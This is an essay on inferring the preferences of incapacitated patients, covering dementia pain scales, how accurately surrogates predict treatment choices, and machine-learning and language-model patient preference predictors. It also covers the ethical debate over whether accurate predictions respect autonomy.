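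Anna mostly ignored the items and talked to the researchers. Measuring how long she handled each object would have missed the conversation she seemed to want most. The researchers then tried chatting with her for ten minutes before the assessment. Another resident, Nina, often said she was lonely when they offered her an activity. Because these women could talk, the researchers had some idea of what their list had left out. Someone who can't speak may have to choose among seven objects when she wants somebody to stay with her.

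### Pain scales

Pain is probably the easiest inner state to infer a want from, because nearly everyone wants it to stop. But it is hard to tell whether someone who can't report pain is feeling it. PAINAD, a widely used scale for advanced dementia, scores each of five things from 0 to 2: breathing, sounds such as moaning, facial expression, body language, and how easily someone can comfort the patient. *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults* (2026) treats a total of 2 or more out of 10 as probable pain and a score of 1 as a warning sign.

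Such scales have helped clinicians recognise pain they would otherwise have missed, according to *Pain in Alzheimer's Disease*, but agitation, restlessness and withdrawal also have many other causes in dementia. If the man only dislikes fish, but frowns and tenses when it arrives, he could score 1 for his face and 1 for his body, which would be enough for "probable pain".

The best check on a behavioural pain scale is to use it on people who can still report their pain. *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6) of the Pain Assessment* cites evidence that one such scale, PAINAD, agrees well with self-reported pain. One study listed in *Chronic pain in Alzheimer disease and the role of neuroimmune interactions* found pain in 42% of people by self-report and 51.8% by PAINAD. Similar totals don't show that the two methods identify the same people. Agreement in people who can still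 describe their pain also may not carry over to those who can't.

Many studies don't make this comparison. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* lists several in which researchers checked one observational scale against others. Two scales that count grimaces will tend to agree whether the grimaces come from pain or fear. In *Pain Assessment in Dementia*, McLennan, Winters and colleagues found 26 observational tools and judged most of the studies behind them low quality.

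Carers can learn more by changing something and watching what happens. *Pain in non-communicative older adults beyond dementia* recommends assessing people while they move, and before and after treatment. For the man with the plate, they might compare soft food with food he has to chew, then try a painkiller. If he takes paracetamol and later eats the fish he had been refusing, a sore mouth becomes a more likely explanation than dislike, especially if this happens on several days. A sedating painkiller would be a worse test, because a drowsy man may stop pushing his plate away while his mouth still hurts.

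## How accurately can relatives and machines predict a patient's choices?

When the man with dementia catches pneumonia, his doctor needs to know whether he would have chosen hospital treatment while he still had capacity. The doctor can't learn this from how he behaves at meals or by asking him now. Researchers therefore study people who can still speak for themselves and check how well others predict what they say.

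The standard test uses pairs, usually a patient and the relative who would act as surrogate. A researcher describes a situation in which the patient could not decide, such as a coma on a breathing machine after a stroke. The patient says whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped. The relative, questioned separately, predicts her answer. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match.

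In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 systematic review of these tests. The review covered 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life, so the figure is weak evidence of how well relatives predict everyday choices. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% across tests that asked about cognitive impairment, with results from 33% to 100%.

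Two common ways of trying to improve surrogates' accuracy seem to do little. In the 2006 review, surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Doctors were less accurate than relatives. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussing treatment mainly makes relatives less likely to say they don't know.

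Some evidence suggests that discussion helps, though. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier conversations were associated with higher accuracy, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted more accurately after hearing the patient talk through her values with a researcher. The benefit may depend on what people discuss, since a daughter who has heard only that her parent doesn't want to be a burden still knows little about whether that parent would want antibiotics.

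### Relatives' own values

Relatives may also be answering a slightly different question from the one the researcher asked. In October 2026, Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published a survey experiment in *JAMA Network Open*. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), respondents read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness and said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. Each respondent considered one patient with dementia and one without. The researchers randomly varied other details, including whether the patient had an advance directive.

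HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports how often the 5,965 respondents recommended the treatment:

| Patient's advance directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

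Even when a patient with dementia had asked for treatment in a written directive, respondents failed to recommend it 59% of the time. They were probably judging what would be good for her, or what they would want in her place, rather than misreading her wishes, which the directive stated. Respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

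Only about a third of the respondents were caring for another adult, and none was deciding for a real patient. The descriptions also didn't say how severe the dementia was or how likely the patient was to survive, so respondents had to make their own assumptions. But an earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues found in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* that when a patient's wishes were unclear, respondents tended to choose the treatment they would want themselves.

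Most relatives don't seem to project their own wishes onto the patient deliberately. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but could not entirely set their own aside. Some of their errors may have come from being more or less willing than their partner to take risks. Projection works quite well for couples who think alike, but fails when the patient wants something her relative would never choose.

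### Predicting from what most people want

The population-level preference predictor is usually called P3 or PPP, and the personalised version P4. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario et al., 2025) describes a "race" towards ever more personal models. The race started in 2007 with a simple rule, which Shalowitz and colleagues based on published surveys of Americans because they had no large database. One survey had found that 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

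The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate. Otherwise it predicts that she would refuse. Many of the scenarios gave no figures, so the team based its predictions for those on whether the description sounded hopeful or bleak.

The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios. Both scores were higher than the overall 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and concerned familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. Even so, a rule that used no information about the individual patient was as accurate as people who had known her for years.

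The relatives may still have known something the rule missed, because two methods can score equally while making different mistakes. The rule is wrong about everyone who disagrees with the majority, while a relative may recognise some of those people and misjudge others who agree with it. For example, the man with dementia will never again reason or communicate well, so the rule predicts that he would refuse the hospital, but his daughter remembers him saying he would always want the extra month.

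A better P3 would use more information about each patient. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) describes the first P3 built with machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and tried to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, a second on information likely to be in a medical record, and a third with added detail about the person's preferences.

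The researchers used fivefold cross-validation so that no model was tested on people whose data it had been trained on. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The models reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, about what earlier studies found for relatives, and all three predicted better than the participants' own partners. The study improves on the 2007 rule in method and sample size, though it covers only one yes-or-no question.

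### Do language models learn the individual?

A P4 is supposed to pick up what is unusual about one patient. Most tests so far have given a language model a few of a person's earlier choices and asked it to predict the next ones.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4's predictions in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two treatments that differ in several ways, here survival, health limitations and cost. The researchers simulated 50 patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. GPT-4 saw 28 of each simulated patient's choices and predicted 20 others with about 70% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

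The same team later described those first patients as having homogeneous preferences, so the experiment mostly tested whether GPT-4 could learn a group's typical trade-offs. The follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, simulated 605 patients with varied preferences. Each chose between pairs of donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work and how long the wait would be. GPT-4 correctly predicted a held-out choice 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, and 80.0% after seeing five.

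Four extra examples therefore added only 4.5 percentage points. One choice reveals little about a person, so most of the accuracy probably came from assumptions that hold for nearly everyone, such as that a kidney that works for longer is better. The simulated answers were also more consistent than real ones, because a statistical formula generated them all, whereas real patients misread questions, get tired and change their minds.

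Results with real people are less encouraging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used data from 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two imaginary patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Eight language models were each given 20 of a person's decisions and predicted the other 20.

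The models were right between 51% and 64% of the time. Adding the examples improved accuracy for four models and reduced it for four others. The examples contained enough information for much simpler programs to learn from. The researchers fitted a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, separately to each person's 20 decisions, and it predicted the rest with 77% accuracy. A small neural network reached 82%.

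Language models may still be able to learn individual preferences. The decisions in this study depended on a few numbers, which suits simple programs, and people were choosing for strangers rather than themselves. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested. The P4 that Earp and colleagues envision would be trained further on the patient's own writing, whereas these models were only given examples in a prompt. In another part of the study, further training on a small set of human decisions brought models closer to what the group as a whole chose. None of these experiments tested a model trained on a patient's emails and medical records, so the P4's central promise is still untested.

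Such a model might pick up a woman's favourite phrases without learning her values, and the familiar phrases would make that failure hard to notice.

### The Singapore prototype

The highest figure comes from a study that measured something slightly different. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore, with an average age of 53, to "train" an AI agent that might one day speak for them. Participants first told the agent which activities mattered to them, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then said whether they would want CPR in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after they had answered.

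Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but they had already read its argument. Their first choices had matched its recommendation in only 56 cases (75%). In the other nine cases where they agreed, participants had first chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, then accepted its answer.

Those nine people may have learned something from the agent. Sim and colleagues suggest that its reasoning could help people reflect, which would be useful to someone planning her care while she still has capacity. But the 86.7% overstates how well the agent predicts choices, because part of it comes from the agent changing people's minds. A patient who had lost capacity could not learn from the agent's argument or resist it. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project developing the idea further, quotes the 86.7% without explaining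 how the team measured agreement.

The sample is also tiny. Even if all 75 answers were independent, the uncertainty around 75% would be about ten points in either direction, and it is probably larger because each participant gave five answers. The study can't show whether the agent predicts choices better than a typical relative does.

### What a high score can hide

A predictor can score well just by giving the popular answer. In Sim and colleagues' study, giving everyone the more common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 first choices (71%), while the agent matched 75%. This comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because nobody knew the popular answers beforehand, but it suggests that the personal details may have added very little.

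*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* contains a more extreme case. Researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time, because 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

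Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the answers would match if surrogates said "yes" just as often but without regard to which patient they were judging. Patients and surrogates each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. With observed agreement of 0.96, kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no better than chance.

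The same caution applies to the Swiss models. A score of 70.6% would be a fair improvement on predicting "yes" for everyone if 60% of participants wanted CPR, but almost none if 70% did. Any study of a predictor should report the model's score next to the score from always predicting the majority answer. It should also report how many of the people with unusual wishes the model got right, because a personal prediction matters most for those patients.

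### When one mistake is worse than the other

An accuracy score counts every error equally, but which error is worse depends on the patient. Withholding treatment from a woman who wanted it may kill her. Treating her against her wishes may cause weeks of suffering, though doctors can often stop the treatment.

Let p be the probability that she would want the treatment. If W is how bad it would be to withhold treatment she wanted, and T how bad to give treatment she didn't want, then treating her does less expected harm when

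p > T / (T + W)

Suppose a predictor estimates a 30% chance that each of two patients would want treatment. The first would think being denied treatment she wanted four times worse than being given treatment she didn't want. Her threshold for treatment is therefore 1/5, or 20%, and her doctors should treat her even though she would probably refuse. The second dreads being kept alive and would weigh the two mistakes the other way round, so her threshold is 80% and her doctors should not treat her. A program that reported only "would refuse" would give the same answer for both patients and omit how differently they weigh the mistakes.

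This calculation needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that among all the patients given a 30% chance of wanting treatment, about 30% do want it. In the follow-up study, GPT-4's average confidence was around 79 out of 100 and its accuracy was 80%. That is encouraging, but the averages can match even when the model is overconfident about some patients and underconfident about others. The predictor would also have to estimate how each patient ranks the two mistakes, which few of these tests cover.

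### Preferences that change or rest on a mistake

All these tests treat what a person says on the day as the right answer, but that answer may not last. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* points out that people's preferences can change after they complete a directive, and that the directive's instructions may not fit the situation they end up in.

In Sim and colleagues' study, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one of their stated preferences during a single session. The activities they valued stayed fairly stable, while their goals for care and their tolerance of pain and cost changed more. One woman cut both tolerance ratings from 5 to 1 after reading about long-term dependency and a move to a nursing home. She may have been considering the question seriously for the first time rather than changing her mind. Still, a predictor using her ratings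 from an hour earlier would have had the wrong numbers. A single session also can't show how much people's wishes change over ten years.

People's preferences change over time, which limits how accurately any relative or model can predict them. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of people's present answers to a yes-or-no question, and 20% of those people would answer differently by the time they fall ill. If the model's errors are unrelated to who changes, it will match the later answers in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. This includes the 4% of cases in which the model was wrong at first but the person later changed to the answer it had predicted. Researchers could measure this instability by asking participants the same questions again some months later. If people agree with their own earlier answers only 80% of the time, a relative who scores 70% is predicting better than that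 score suggests.

Some stated preferences also rest on false beliefs. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, surveyed older adults in Switzerland and found that those who overestimated how often CPR works were more likely to want it. Some of them might decline it if they knew the real odds. A model trained on their answers would reproduce the effects of this mistake, and its predictions would be scored as correct because they matched those answers. A relative who predicted that her husband would refuse CPR once a doctor explained his chances would be marked wrong. Researchers could avoid some of these errors by explaining the survival figures before asking people what they want.

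### Why nobody can check the prediction that matters

Doctors need a prediction of a patient's choice when she lacks the capacity to make it, but by then researchers can't check the prediction against her own answer. Shalowitz and colleagues say this is why studies rely on hypothetical scenarios. They suspect that these scenarios overstate how accurate surrogates are, since a relative at a real bedside has to take in complicated medical facts while frightened and grieving. Fear and grief don't affect a computer's prediction, but it may depend on out-of-date records or a doctor's guess at the prognosis.

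Researchers could check predictions indirectly in two ways, but both have limits. They could record people's wishes now and compare them with a prediction made years later, after some have lost capacity. That would show whether the model can recover an old answer, but not whether the patient would still have given it. They could also question people who regain capacity, for example after sedation in intensive care. But those people know how their treatment turned out, which may influence what they say they would have wanted, and patients who died can't be asked. This second check also can't be used for advanced dementia, because patients don't recover from it.

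The best available test would probably be to follow people from the early stages of dementia, when many can still answer some treatment questions because capacity is specific to each decision. Researchers could repeat those questions as the illness progressed and see whether predictions made from earlier data stayed accurate. A steady fall in accuracy would be a good reason to distrust the model later on, while stable accuracy would give doctors some reason to rely on it a little beyond the last point at which its predictions could be checked.

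Even that test couldn't check the prediction that substituted judgment requires, because the man with pneumonia never makes the choice his daughter has to predict, so no record of it could exist. His past may make one answer much more likely, as she believes. But for a treatment he never thought about, there may be no correct answer for a relative or a machine to predict.

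## Does an accurate prediction respect the person's autonomy?

Suppose an 81-year-old woman is unconscious after a stroke. A population-based predictor (P3) correctly estimates that she would refuse a breathing machine, based on her age, her education and the region where she grew up. Her own reason, which nobody wrote down, was that her sister had spent four months on such a machine. If the doctors follow the prediction, she gets the treatment she would have chosen, but her sister's experience plays no part in the decision.

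*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided with capacity and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. A perfect predictor would settle the question, but people could still disagree about whether matching the answer is enough to respect the patient's autonomy.

### Right answers on the wrong grounds

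In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares the P3 to statistical sentencing. A judge setting a prison sentence should consider what disposes the defendant to reoffend rather than how often people of his race do. Sharadin argues that a decision about resuscitation should likewise rest on whatever disposes this patient to want or refuse it. On the strictest version of the objection, surrogates may use only reasons and evidence that the patient herself would have considered.

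Defenders of the P3 reply that the program uses the woman's home region only as evidence of what she probably wants, much as a doctor uses a rash as evidence of measles, and never as a reason to withhold treatment. Its prediction doesn't imply that she had to choose as her neighbours would, since the program will be wrong about some of them. The comparison with sentencing is also weaker than it looks, because prison is a harm that the state has to justify, whereas a prediction is meant to give the patient what she wants when neither option is the default.

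The defenders also imagine a game show in which a couple win a million dollars if the wife correctly guesses which treatments her husband would want. He would surely want her to use any evidence that helps her guess correctly, including facts he would never give as reasons for his choices. But the prize depends only on accuracy, so the example doesn't show that accuracy is all he would want from someone deciding whether he lives.

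Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds the defence of the P3 by Jardas and colleagues convincing, but objects that people can also have preferences about how others work out what they want. If a woman would hate to be profiled, even an accurate profile goes against her preferences. Mainz thinks this counts against using the P3, although other reasons could outweigh it. The objection would also apply only to some patients, since Funer and Hempeler cite research in which many people said they would accept a predictor.

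The wrong-grounds objection applies to many relatives too. A son who reasons that most people his mother's age would refuse makes the same kind of inference as the P3. If he assumes that she wants what he would want, his grounds are even further from her reasons. Even a careful daughter uses evidence that was never her mother's reason. If her mother left the room whenever a hospital drama came on, that is a clue to what her mother wanted, but her mother wouldn't have cited it to explain refusing a ventilator.

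So the strict version would rule out most substituted judgment. On a milder, more plausible version, surrogates should look for the patient's own reasons and not let a statistic displace them. A daughter who knows about her aunt's four months on the machine can look for those reasons, but a P3 that uses only demographic facts can't. The milder version doesn't count against using the P3 for a patient with no family and no known history, because there are no known reasons for the statistic to displace.

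### A predictor trained on the person's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalised predictor (P4), largely to meet this objection. The paper begins with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Even if most women like her would refuse tube feeding, her own writing might suggest that she would want it.

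The P4 could learn from several kinds of material:

- her emails and posts, along with records of her past treatment decisions
- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
- experiments, perhaps in the form of a game, that make her trade one outcome against another
- what her relatives say about her
- any of these, added to a model already trained on population data

It would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly she would want it, and how she would want others to decide for her, such as how much say her family should have. That last prediction is relevant to Mainz's objection, but a person who hated being profiled would hardly be reassured to learn that a profile had predicted they would hate it.

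Personal data may still have nothing to do with a person's reasons. The proposal allows the model to learn from purchasing and browsing histories. If people who buy certain things tend to refuse ventilators, a woman's purchases would help predict whether she would refuse one, but they would no more be her reason for refusing than the region where she grew up. The P4 therefore avoids the wrong-grounds objection only when it uses material that expresses what the person cares about.

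### Critics of the personalised predictor

The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal and more elsewhere. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to all the published criticism they could find. Much of the dispute is about a system that is still unfinished. Ferrario et al. point out that no hospital has adopted any preference predictor in the 18 years since researchers first suggested one.

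Starke and Jox argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that a language model cannot understand a patient's reasons. In their view, respecting her autonomy means grasping and applying her reasoning, which takes long acquaintance with her and her story, and only another autonomous agent can fully do this. Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 has a narrower purpose. If a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family benefits from knowing that, even if nobody understands why.

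They also point out that a model can give reasons for people to check. It might cite an email in which John told a friend, whose father could not communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. This is a good answer if the email exists, but then the email itself should persuade the family, and they could have read it without a prediction. If nobody can trace the reason to anything John said, it may be made up.

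The second dispute is over the data. People often post a flattering version of their lives, and they may talk about illness in public in ways meant to please others or avoid criticism. Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 could use interviews and health records instead, that some people are more candid online than face to face, and that people also give respectable answers when they plan their care with a doctor. The last point is fair, but someone filling in an advance directive at least knows what it is for, so she can take more care over it than she would over a joke to a friend.

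Candid data can also mislead. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, give the example of someone who consistently posts that she would rather die than live with a severe spinal injury. Many people with such injuries find life better than they had expected. A model that learned from her posts would repeat a prediction that may be wrong. Earp and colleagues reply to a similar worry that the right comparison is with current practice, where directives and relatives' memories preserve the same mistakes.

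The wording of the question may also change the answer. Sharadin notes that politeness, punctuation and word choice can affect what a language model produces. Starke and Jox observe that nobody would rely on a human surrogate whose position on life support changed with the phrasing of the question. Earp and colleagues accept the problem but think better techniques and systematic testing could reduce it, and they point out that phrasing sways people too.

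Testers could at least detect this problem by asking the model the same question in twenty ways and having it give no answer if the results conflict. But a model that always gave the most popular answer would pass this test.

### Who would really be deciding?

Starke and Jox also worry about responsibility. Nobody can find out afterwards whether a decision to end life support was what the patient wanted, so relatives and doctors, who have to live with that doubt, may be tempted to hand the decision to a machine. Starke and Jox doubt that anyone will feel free to disregard a machine that proves more accurate than relatives and doctors, so in practice "the P4 will decide, not the surrogate". Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues add that courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so clinicians might feel bound by a tool presented as delivering it.

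Earp and colleagues reply that using the P4 should be optional, that families should receive counselling about what its output means, and that hospital policy should keep people responsible for the decision. Such a policy would settle who is accountable, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to agree with the prediction. In the Singapore study by Sim and colleagues, some participants dropped their own first choice after reading the agent's argument, even though they were deciding for themselves. A daughter guessing what her father wanted would have less reason than those participants to trust her own view over a prediction.

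Critics also worry that a relative who disagrees with the prediction may feel she has to prove her case. Earp and colleagues reply that clinicians already expect relatives to give reasons, and that families who don't want this pressure could decline to see the prediction. They think a disagreement might help a relative notice that she is acting on her own grief or financial worries, but concede that it could also cause her more stress.

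A disagreement between a model and a relative is weak evidence that the relative is wrong. Suppose a model and a daughter are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so each is right in half of those cases. The daughter would have much reason to doubt herself only if the model were clearly more accurate than she is, and earlier tests have not shown that any P4 is.

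### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails whatever a patient has left behind. Her argument has four premises:

1. A P4 should predict the patient's choice accurately, and should base the prediction on her own views.
2. Her digital record either contains views that bear on the decision or it doesn't.
3. If it does, people would do better to look at them directly.
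4. If it doesn't, the model has to rely on patterns learned from other people, while appearing to speak for her.

The first premise is fair to the P4's designers, who offered it as an answer to the wrong-grounds objection. Someone who cares only about accuracy could reject the premise's second half. Marchegiani accepts that we don't yet know how accurate the P4 is without direct evidence, and that patients or relatives might choose to use a model that did better than human surrogates.

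To support the third premise, she imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. A month earlier, Alice had told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 trained on that message might correctly report that she would refuse life support, but the training discards the message's date, audience and tone. Her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see that it was recent and part of a serious conversation.

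The loss matters most when the evidence conflicts. In another version, Alice belonged for years to a church that taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she often repeated this. Lately she had told a friend she had doubts, while telling her family what they wanted to hear. A language model tends to reproduce the view that appears most often, so it would probably predict that she wanted life support. Engineers could give recent messages more weight, but that might not help, because she was writing to her friend and her family during the same months.

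The fourth premise concerns the case where Alice never wrote anything relevant. The P4 would still produce an answer, and her family could not tell that it came from general patterns in the underlying model. They would know to treat a P3's answer with caution because a P3 is openly statistical. They are more likely to mistake the P4's answer for Alice's own view if it is written in her style.

### Retrieving what the person said

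Marchegiani's alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, searches a person's record and shows what the person wrote, word for word. The software first divides the record into passages and labels each with its date and source. It then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A doctor's question becomes two statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its opposite. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement and displays them in two groups, with links to the originals.

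Alice's family might see an email to her sister about not wanting to live on machines, next to a message saying she didn't want to leave her children alone. They would have to weigh the two themselves. Marchegiani sees this as an advantage, because a single confident answer would hide the conflict. She acknowledges that the search could miss something, or could expose an affair or a friend's secrets. Someone bound by confidentiality could check the results before the family saw them.

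The retriever also interprets more than it seems to. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and an email telling colleagues that her faith matters to her as evidence for it. Neither item mentions life support, so selecting them and assigning each to a side already suggests what they mean. The family can at least see the evidence and disagree with the sorting, which they couldn't do with a P4.

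The second premise is the weakest, because a record can reveal someone's values without containing any statement about the decision. Suppose a woman gave up a well-paid job when her employer began to supervise her closely, refused strong painkillers after an operation because they clouded her mind, and complained for years about people carrying her shopping. Together these facts suggest that she would dread permanent dependence, though none of them shows whether she would want a ventilator. A search for passages resembling "I want to be kept alive" could miss all three, while a P4 might detect the pattern. In 2024, Earp and colleagues described preferences of this kind as encoded in a person's material "if only implicitly".

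Marchegiani could reply that the model still needs other people's data to draw a conclusion about ventilators from facts about shopping bags. It does, but the woman's daughter would also rely on what she knows about people in general. The model's inference still starts from things that express the woman's values, which is what matters. So the dilemma leaves out a case in which the P4 could be both helpful and necessary.

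There is limited evidence that models can infer a person's values from a pattern. Earp and colleagues cite a study that used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani objects that the researchers put each interview directly into the model's prompt, whereas a P4 would learn from the data through further training. This objection applies more to the P4's proposed design than to the idea of inferring values. But the interviews also covered topics such as immigration policy, so the transcripts may already have contained some of the survey answers.

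Even if the P4 can find such patterns, Marchegiani is right that a family couldn't tell a real one from a guess. It would help to replace the patient's record with a stranger's, as in the profile test for communication aids. If the prediction didn't change, that would suggest her record had added nothing. A better design might combine the two systems. A model would propose a pattern and quote the passages it was based on, and her daughter could say whether it had interpreted them correctly.

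### Getting what she wanted and deciding for herself

Suppose two men both receive the comfort care they would have chosen. The first signed a directive asking for it. The second left no instructions, so his doctors relied on a prediction. Only the first man made the decision himself, even though the prediction about the second was correct.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy means sovereignty, neither a prediction nor a relative's guess serves it, because neither helps the patient understand the options, weigh them and decide. If autonomy means authenticity, so that what happens to a patient should fit her own preferences and values, an accurate prediction can serve it, whether it comes from a daughter or a machine. The P4's supporters therefore have a good case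 that it serves authenticity, but almost none that it serves sovereignty.

Annoni thinks that acting on a person's presumed values is not enough to respect her autonomy. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reconstruct his argument in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. If it were enough, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever that fitted her values. They reply that a competent patient can be asked, so her actual choice comes first. When a patient cannot be asked, following her values respects her autonomy more than ignoring them would, though it falls short of consent.

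That explains what is wrong with the placebo. Earp and colleagues also argue that Annoni's standard would imply that accepted practices, such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients, are wrong. This argument is less convincing, because the duty to save lives may justify such treatment without any claim to respect the patient's autonomy.

Funer and Hempeler draw a related point from the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who describe advance directives as "performative, not merely evidentiary". A directive is evidence of what someone wants, but signing it is also an act, like making a promise. If a man correctly predicts that his neighbour would have sold him her car for £3,000, he still hasn't bought it. Similarly, a correct prediction that a patient would have agreed to an operation is not consent. It gives her surrogate a good reason to agree, but the permission comes from the surrogate.

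While she still has capacity, a patient could sign a statement asking her doctors to follow a P4, much as she might appoint her sister to decide for her. The prediction would then carry some of the authority of her own choice, and Mainz's objection would no longer apply to her. She would need to understand what she was authorising, including how often the model is wrong.

Earp and colleagues move further from actual choice in their 2026 reply to another critic, Schwan. They say the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's values, even if she would have chosen something else out of fear or weakness of will. If a morbid fear of needles had made her refuse an intravenous drug, they would not treat that as a reason to withhold it now. This is humane, but someone has to decide which of her fears to discount, and she might have considered her fear a good reason to refuse. It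 also complicates testing, since a P4 that correctly discounted her fear would be marked wrong when scored against her stated choice.

Daus (2025) argues in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy* that autonomy includes working out which of one's preferences are worth living by. A man may want more time with his grandchildren but also want to avoid ever being a burden. His emails could show how often he expressed each wish, but he may never have decided which should take priority. Daus draws on existentialist philosophy to argue that facing death pushes people to settle such questions, and fears that patients and their relatives will leave them to a preference predictor.

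The danger is that patients who still have capacity will put off thinking about death because they expect software to work out their wishes later. The same software could also prompt them to think. Other commentators have suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive for its user to correct. She would do the thinking that Daus values if she questioned the draft, but she could also sign it unread without having made up her mind.

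Funer and Hempeler would rather put effort into digital tools that help people plan their care. Earp and colleagues agree about the ideal but say decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to plan. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes patients more likely to receive care that matches their goals.

### Predictions as evidence of best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest avoiding much of this dispute by using predictors for best-interests decisions instead, which they say are common in intensive care. Predictions could make these decisions faster, more consistent and more accurate. They argue that this use would be valuable even if a very strong version of the objection to impersonal data were correct, and that it would give developers a relatively uncontroversial "safe harbour"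 in which to improve the technology.

The wrong-grounds objection is much weaker here, because a best-interests decision isn't meant to follow the patient's own reasoning. If 80% of people in a similar position would refuse a treatment after learning what it involves, that is some evidence that the treatment would be a bad experience for her. It may also correct a doctor's assumption that everyone wants what he would want.

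If the prediction is used as evidence of the patient's best interests, it can no longer be treated as her own choice. It is weighed alongside her pain and her chances of recovery, and any evidence of her actual wishes would come first. Using people's choices as evidence of what is good for them also needs an argument. Some people refuse treatment to spare their families expense, and their refusal is little evidence of whether the treatment would benefit them. A survey that recorded only their choices would miss this, so a predictor of best interests would also need data on their reasons.

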